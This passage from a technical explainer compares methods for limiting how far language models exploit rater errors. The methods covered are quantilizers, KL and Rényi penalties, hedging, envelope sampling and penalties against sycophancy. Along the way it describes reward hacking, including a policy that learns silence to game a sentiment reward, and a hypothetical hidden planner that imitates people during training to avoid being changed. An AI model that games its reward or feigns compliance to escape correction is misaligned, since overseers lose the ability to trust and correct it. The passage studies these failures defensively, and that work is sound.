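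A wrong comparison has a limited effect here because it changes only one training example, but the effects can still accumulate if raters keep making the same mistake. Suppose every round compares each demonstration with a fresh answer from an exact clone and keeps the one with the higher score. One round is equivalent to best-of-2. The second round compares two answers that have each already won a comparison, so two rounds are equivalent to best-of-4, and k rounds to best-of-2^k. In the running example, the error rate falls from 10% to 2.8% after one round, then rises to 3.9% after two, 7.7% after three and 47% after six.

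This idealized calculation assumes that raters check every example in every round and their mistakes favor the same kind of answer each time. Ye and colleagues saw no such collapse over several rounds. Their raters' errors may have been less consistent than the error in the running example, or the answers the raters overrated may have been too rare to spread in that time. The experiments compared label refinement only with DPO, so they don't show whether it would do better than best-of-n or reinforcement learning with a separate reward model.

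## Methods between imitation and optimization

Several methods are designed to gain some of the benefit of optimizing for ratings while limiting how far a policy can exploit the raters' errors. Each method requires developers to know different things about those errors, and these requirements largely determine where it works.

### The debate over imitation and maximization

The safety argument for imitation is that a good copy of a person does only what people do. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, point out that no human has gained total control over humanity. An AI that did so would be easy to tell apart from a person, but an imitator is trained to be indistinguishable from one.

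Cohen and Hutter reply to six counterarguments, most of which involve a goal-directed part of the model taking over its behavior. In one, the model learns to pursue goals as effectively as possible instead of the way people do, and that may involve seizing power. Cohen and Hutter answer that the training data are full of people pursuing goals in limited, ordinary ways, so this model would predict the data badly. In another, a hidden planner imitates people during training to avoid being changed, then acts on its own goals. They answer that the planner's only contribution to accuracy would be approving the output of the part that does the imitating, so training would tend to overwrite it. They concede that this argument isn't conclusive.

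A weakness of the basic argument is that almost nobody has had the chance to take total control, so there is little historical evidence of what people would do with it. The argument also covers only catastrophes that no demonstrator causes, and an exact copy of the demonstrators would still make their ordinary mistakes.

Christiano agrees in his essay on Arbital that imitation has much appeal, because an AI that does only what its user would do rules out most catastrophes in a simple, easily understood way. He doesn't think it matters much that people are bad at some tasks, such as steering a robot by remote control, because an AI could imitate a person who already has help from a simpler AI. But machines can't match people exactly, as with the block-stacking robot, so he thinks it is sensible to fall back on maximization. The AI could infer what the person was trying to achieve and pursue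 that, or maximize a rater's score for how well its actions reproduce the intended behavior.

Maximizing a rater's score is also attractive because judging an answer is often easier than producing one. Checking a completed Sudoku grid takes a minute or two, while solving it can take much longer. This advantage shrinks when checking requires nearly as much work or knowledge as answering, and it disappears when the rater shares the mistake. Suppose 60% of people hold a misconception, and as raters they choose whichever answer they believe. An exact imitator repeats the misconception 60% of the time. The misconception also wins 60% of comparisons, which gives it a score lead of 0.41. Reinforcement learning with β = 0.1 then raises its share of answers to 99%.

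### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a compromise called quantilization in a paper for a 2016 workshop. A q-quantilizer ranks the answers from a trusted distribution by score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of these at random. MIRI's *New paper*, an announcement of the work, suggests weighting actions by how likely a person is to take them, so a model trained by imitation could supply the trusted distribution. With the base policy in that role, and setting aside ties at the cutoff,

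π_q(y) = π₀(y)/q for answers in the top fraction q, and 0 for all others.

At q = 1 this is imitation. As q approaches zero, it becomes maximization among the answers that the base policy can give.

A quantilizer limits harm even if nobody knows which answers are harmful. Let c(y) be the hidden cost of answer y, which can be anything that isn't negative. Since π_q(y) is never more than π₀(y)/q,

E_q[c] = Σ π_q(y) c(y) ≤ Σ [π₀(y)/q] c(y) = E₀[c]/q.

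A 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 10 times the base policy's, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most 100 times the base policy's. For example, if the base policy causes a million dollars of damage once in a million answers, its expected cost is one dollar per answer, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most 100 dollars per answer.

In the running example, quantilizing gives these results:

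| q | Plainly bad | Overrated | Total error | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1% | 10% | 0.92 |
| 0.91 | 0% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 2% | 2% | 1.02 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 10% | 10% | 1.10 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 2.00 |

The quantilizer has its lowest error rate, 1.1%, at q = 0.91, compared with 2.8% for best-of-2 and 6.25% for the best KL penalty. At that setting, it discards every plainly bad answer and otherwise leaves the base policy unchanged. Nearly all the benefit of the ratings comes from removing answers the rater clearly rejects, and the added risk comes from searching for the ones the rater likes most.

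Best-of-n has a similar guarantee. It makes no answer more than n times as likely, so its expected cost is at most n times the base policy's, the same limit as for a quantilizer with q = 1/n. MIRI notes that quantilizers are optimal among strategies with this kind of limit. A limit that holds for every possible cost must hold for a cost that falls on a single answer, so no answer can be more than 1/q times as likely as under the base policy. A quantilizer gets the highest average score within this limit because it gives the top-scoring answers as much probability as the limit allows.

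Best-of-n does better if the limit is on KL divergence instead. A 0.1-quantilizer has a KL divergence of ln 10 ≈ 2.30 from the base policy, about the same as best-of-26. Its answers outrank a fresh answer from the base policy 95% of the time, compared with 96% for best-of-26. But a rare mistake can become up to 26 times as common under best-of-26, compared with up to 10 times under the quantilizer.

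A quantilizer is also simple to run unless q is very small. Developers could generate 100 answers and return one of the ten highest-scoring at random. An answer with probability p appears 100p times on average, and each appearance has at most a one-in-ten chance of being returned, so the probability of returning that answer is at most 10p.

### Choosing q, and when the limit is too weak

To choose q, developers need an upper limit on the base policy's expected hidden cost, k, in the same units as the score. A quantilizer's expected score minus its expected cost is then at least

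E_q[r] − k/q.

If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the top fraction q has an average score of 1 − q/2, and the guaranteed value is highest at q = √(2k). With k = 0.005, q = 0.1 is best and guarantees 0.90. Plain imitation and a 0.01-quantilizer each guarantee only 0.495, because the quantilizer raises the average score and the limit on expected harm by the same amount. When k is 0.5 or more, imitation has the best guarantee.

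The limit is weaker over a series of decisions. If developers applied a 0.5-quantilizer separately to each of 100 tokens, each token would be at most twice as likely as before, but a particular text could be 2^100 times as likely. To keep the original limit, they would have to quantilize whole answers, or whole plans in a longer task, and good ones may be too rare to find by sampling. Taylor notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

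The paper also warns about settings in which ordinary actions tend to be very good or very bad. Suppose half of a person's actions do 1,000 units of good, half do 1,000 units of harm, and the score captures neither effect. On average, the person does no net harm. But the top-scoring tenth of these actions could all be harmful, so a 0.1-quantilizer could do 1,000 units of harm each time. Before counting any good, its expected harm would be only twice the person's, well within the tenfold limit, but it would do none of the good that offsets the person's harm.

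### A family of penalties from maximization to quantilization

Taylor also described how quantilizers relate to the KL penalty, in *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective*. The Rényi divergence is a family of measures with a setting α:

D_α(π‖π₀) = [1/(α − 1)] ln Σ π(y)^α π₀(y)^(1−α).

Limits fill in the values where the formula breaks down. At α = 1 it becomes the KL divergence, and at α = ∞ it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio π(y)/π₀(y). An agent in this family maximizes

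E_π[r(y)] − β D_α(π‖π₀).

With α = 1, the solution is the penalized optimum π* from reinforcement learning, and with α = ∞ it is a quantilizer. With α = 0, the penalty is zero for any policy that gives every possible answer some probability, so the agent can put almost all its probability on the highest-scoring answer. At any α above zero, a large enough β keeps the policy close to imitation.

A higher α protects better against rare mistakes becoming common. Suppose a policy raises the probability of a mistake from 1% to 10% and scales down all other answers evenly. The divergence is 0 for α = 0, 0.14 for α = 1, 0.60 for α = 2 and 2.30 for α = ∞. KL divergence (α = 1) averages over all the answers, so it stays small when most of them are about as likely as before, while the divergence at α = ∞ depends only on the largest proportional increase.

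Even at α = ∞, however, a penalty behaves differently from a fixed limit. In the running example, the best policy has an error rate of 1.1% when β is between about 0.22 and 0.96. Just below 0.22, the extra score exceeds the whole penalty, and the best policy jumps to 100% overrated answers. Developers can avoid this jump by setting q directly.

Taylor's own objection involves an AI that can solve Sudoku puzzles, but not the way a person would. If it imitates how people fill in the grid, it usually gets the puzzle wrong. Suppose the imitator succeeds once in a million attempts. A 0.01-quantilizer built on it will succeed at most once in 10,000. A KL penalty lets the AI solve the puzzle every time for a penalty of only 13.8β, but it gives little assurance that the AI's method will resemble a person's. Any limit strict enough to suppress rare mistakes will also suppress equally rare correct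 answers.

### Regularized best-of-n and its worst case

Regularized best-of-n adjusts each answer's score before choosing the highest-scoring one. Ichihara and colleagues compared several versions. One adds β times the logarithm of the answer's probability under the base policy. Another subtracts β times the answer's average distance in meaning from the other samples. A third subtracts β divided by the answer's length, which penalizes short answers.

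They also studied a version that samples from the penalized optimum π* instead of picking one winner, and they explained its penalty as protection against a worst case. Let e(y) be the amount by which the reward model overrates answer y. For any policy, the score minus the KL penalty equals the lowest average true score that is possible if the errors satisfy

Σ π₀(y) exp(e(y)/β) ≤ 1.

The protection therefore depends on how large the errors are and how often the base policy gives the misrated answers. In the running example, suppose a sound answer is truly worth 1 and a flawed one 0, so the only error is 2 points on overrated answers. The sum is then 1.06 at β = 1, slightly over the limit. Subtracting a constant from every error makes the condition hold but lowers the guarantee by the same constant. The guaranteed true value is then 0.90, and the actual value is 0.94. At β = 0.2, the guarantee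 is 0.09 and the actual value is 0.38. The theorem is correct at both settings, but it guarantees very little when β is too small for the errors.

Ichihara and colleagues generated 128 answers to each prompt, chose among them using one of five reward models, and judged the results with a sixth. The version with the worst-case guarantee lost to ordinary best-of-n in every setting, winning at most 43% of comparisons. The researchers suggest that the real errors may have been larger than the theorem allows, but they didn't check. The distance-based version mostly tied with best-of-n. Its highest win rate, 62%, came with a reward model so poor on that dataset that random choice also beat best-of-n.

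Penalizing short answers produced win rates between 49.9% and 54.8%. Since the judge was itself a reward model, part of the gain may reflect its bias toward longer answers. In all the versions, choosing β requires a validation set with trusted scores.

### Hedging with a sample of true scores

Hedging uses trusted scores more directly, to estimate where stronger selection stops helping. The HedgeTune algorithm from Khalaf and colleagues takes a sample of answers that have both reward-model scores and true scores, then finds the setting at which slightly more optimization would not change the average true score. It works for best-of-n and for two softer methods. Soft best-of-n draws n answers and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λr), where r is the reward model's score, so a small λ makes the choice nearly random. Best-of-Poisson varies the number of draws randomly around a chosen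 average, which closely approximates the penalized optimum when scores are spread evenly.

The researchers tested hedging on small reward models trained on labels from a larger one, in some cases with 25% label noise. When the true score under ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ kept the score at its peak. When a reward model's ratings consistently disagreed with the true scores, the best λ was zero, which means ignoring the ratings and imitating.

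Hedging requires a sample that includes the rater's important mistakes and a scorer who recognizes them. If 0.01% of the base policy's answers are overrated, a random sample of 1,000 answers has only about a 10% chance of including one.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) proposes envelope sampling, which looks for a score's mistakes among the answers that optimization would produce. Developers estimate which answers a policy would give after being optimized for the current score, with extra weight on its rarer answers. Experts label a sample of these answers, and developers use the labels to correct the score before the final optimization.

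The paper's simplified model closely resembles the running example, with one good answer and K bad ones that the judge overrates. Suppose 100 bad answers together make up 1% of the base policy's output, and each appears once in 10,000 answers. Then 7,000 labels on ordinary output would miss about half of them, and strong optimization would find the ones that were missed. Under the paper's assumptions, about 1,500 labels on envelope samples would catch all 100 with 95% probability. In experiments on writing clinical notes and on sycophancy, reward hacking persisted when the judge was corrected with ordinary samples, but envelope samples reduced it.

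The method requires experts who can recognize the judge's mistakes, but developers don't need to know in advance which answers the judge misrates. It also assumes that the true score stays within a certain distance of the current one. Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption usually can't be verified.

### Pessimism about unfamiliar answers

Developers can also lower the score of any answer that looks unfamiliar, which doesn't require expert labels. *From Curiosity to Caution* argues that nobody can list every way to exploit a reward model, but that typical answers are easy to collect. The researchers trained a small network on typical answers to grade-school mathematics problems to predict the reward model's internal features. The network predicts poorly on unusual answers, so they subtracted its prediction error from the reward model's score.

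They then ran best-of-n on three sets of problems, using a language model with 3 billion parameters. The table shows the best accuracy at any n and the accuracy at n = 512:

| Problems | Reward model alone | Unfamiliarity alone | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 81.3%, then 80.3% | 82.6%, then 81.1% |
| Harder mathematics | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 13.6%, then 11.9% | 12.3%, then 10.1% |
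| Varied reasoning tasks | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 22.9%, then 22.1% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |

The penalty reduced the decline, even on tasks unlike those the network had learned from. But on the second and third sets, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar-looking answer worked better. These results are stronger evidence that this reward model failed on those tasks than that combining the two scores works well.

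The method assumes that overrated answers look unusual. This is plausible for garbled text or strange formatting, but much less so for an invented court ruling in ordinary legal prose, which may look like a sound answer. A mistake that the base policy makes once in a hundred answers may not look unusual either, because the network will have seen many examples of it during training.

### The smallest penalty that prevents amplification

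Developers can target a mistake if they can specify it. Shapira and colleagues consider policies that agree with a user's false belief no more often than the base policy does, and look for the one closest to the penalized optimum π*. Their Theorem 6 shows that developers can get this policy by subtracting a fixed amount λ from the score of every answer that agrees with the false belief.

To find λ, let p be the base policy's rate of agreement, and let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of exp(r/β) over its agreeing and correcting answers. After the subtraction, the odds of agreement are

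[p/(1 − p)] · (m₁/m₀) · exp(−λ/β).

These equal the original odds when

λ = β ln(m₁/m₀).

If this is negative, optimization already makes agreement rarer, so no penalty is needed.

The same calculation applies to invented rulings in the running example. At β = 0.2, the required penalty is about 1.02, which lowers their score from 2 to just under 1, the score of a sound answer. With this penalty, overrated answers stay at 1% instead of rising to 62%, and optimization still removes nearly all the plainly bad answers. The total error rate is 1.1%.

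This remedy requires more knowledge of the rater's mistakes than the others, because it needs a detector that recognizes them during training. If the detector missed one invented ruling in ten, the missed ones would keep their score of 2, and overrated answers would grow to about 15% of the output. Sycophancy is hard to detect reliably, because a user's belief may be implicit and an answer can endorse it through emphasis alone. Shapira and colleagues warn that optimization could exploit the detector's own errors.

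Finding a separate λ for each prompt would also take a lot of work, and the values might not carry over to new prompts, so they derive a version that uses a single λ for all prompts. They cite an earlier experiment in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy under best-of-n. They haven't tested whether the smallest penalty preserves more of the benefits of optimization than cruder penalties do.

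### When the trusted policy is only an imitation

Quantilizers and KL penalties keep a policy close to a base policy, which developers trust because it imitates people. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that staying close to an imitator doesn't guarantee staying close to the person it imitates.

Their first example is simple. Suppose a person never takes some action, an imitator takes it 1% of the time, and the optimized policy is identical to the imitator. Then

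KL(person‖imitator) = ln(1/0.99) ≈ 0.01,

KL(policy‖imitator) = 0,

KL(policy‖person) = ∞.

Unlike an ordinary distance, KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so two distributions that are both close to a third can still be far from each other. Imitation training brings the imitator close to the human distribution, and the KL penalty keeps the optimized policy close to the imitator, but safety depends on the policy being close to the human distribution, which neither guarantees.

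Their main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the person's behavior, and halves a program's initial weight for each extra bit of length. Any program that predicts the person well has a variant that behaves the same way until some event first happens, then acts to maximize the reward. The variant is only slightly longer if the event and the reward are easy to describe. Until the event happens, both programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data can change their relative weights.

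When the event happens, the imitator must therefore give some probability to reward-maximizing behavior, even if the person would never behave that way. If the modification takes 20 extra bits, that probability is about one in a million. A policy that adopts the behavior with certainty then has a KL divergence of at most about 14 nats from the imitator, however long it acts, because the small probability counts only once toward the total. More training data helps only by making simple new events rarer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

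The theorem is compatible with Cohen and Hutter's defense of imitation. On its own, this imitator would start maximizing reward only about once in a million such events, whereas an optimizer can search for that behavior. A 0.01-quantilizer over the imitator's complete future behavior would raise the chance to at most about one in 10,000, but a KL budget of 14 would allow the behavior to become certain.

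To test whether something similar happens in practice, the researchers used Mixtral, an open language model trained to predict text, as the imitator. A policy built on Mixtral played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral itself wrote the student's replies. The policy received a reward when the student's replies had positive sentiment. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The researchers gave the policy a total KL budget of 10 or 20 for each 256-token conversation.

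The policy learned to say nothing, which often led the student to say nothing too. It used most of its budget on the first few silent turns. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing used very little of it. With a budget of 20, the policy also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more rewarded replies into the conversation. GPT-3.5 rated the original model's teaching above the optimized policy's in 85% of comparisons at a budget of 10 and 89% at a budget of 20.

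A budget of 10 corresponds roughly to behavior that the imitator would produce once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly answer a student with silence, so they think the policy was further from people than from the imitator, though they didn't measure this. The experiment also doesn't test the whole theorem, since silence is a simple behavior for reasons unrelated to the reward. It does show that a limit that looks strict per token, here about 0.04, can let a policy change its behavior completely. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was at least as common.

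As a remedy, they propose replacing the imitator with a pessimistic one from earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. It keeps a set of plausible explanations of the person's behavior and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one explanation predicts that the person turns left 90% of the time and right 10%, while another predicts 60% and 40%. The pessimistic imitator turns left 60% of the time and right 10%, and asks a person for help the other 30%.

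If the correct explanation is in the set, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. For any policy π, it follows that

KL(π‖pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(π‖person),

so a limit on the first is also a limit on the second. An action the person would never take gets zero probability, and no finite KL budget allows it.

The system asks for help less often over time, but the decline may be slow. The proof guarantees only that the cubed probabilities of asking have a finite sum. A probability of 1/√t at step t would meet this condition, and the system would still ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps. Nobody has a practical way to build such an imitator for language models. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might be a start, but they are reluctant to rely on an ensemble where a catastrophe is possible.

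Even a perfect version would protect only against actions the person never takes. If a lawyer cites a nonexistent ruling in 1% of answers, a policy that cites one in every answer has a KL divergence of just 4.6 nats from the lawyer.
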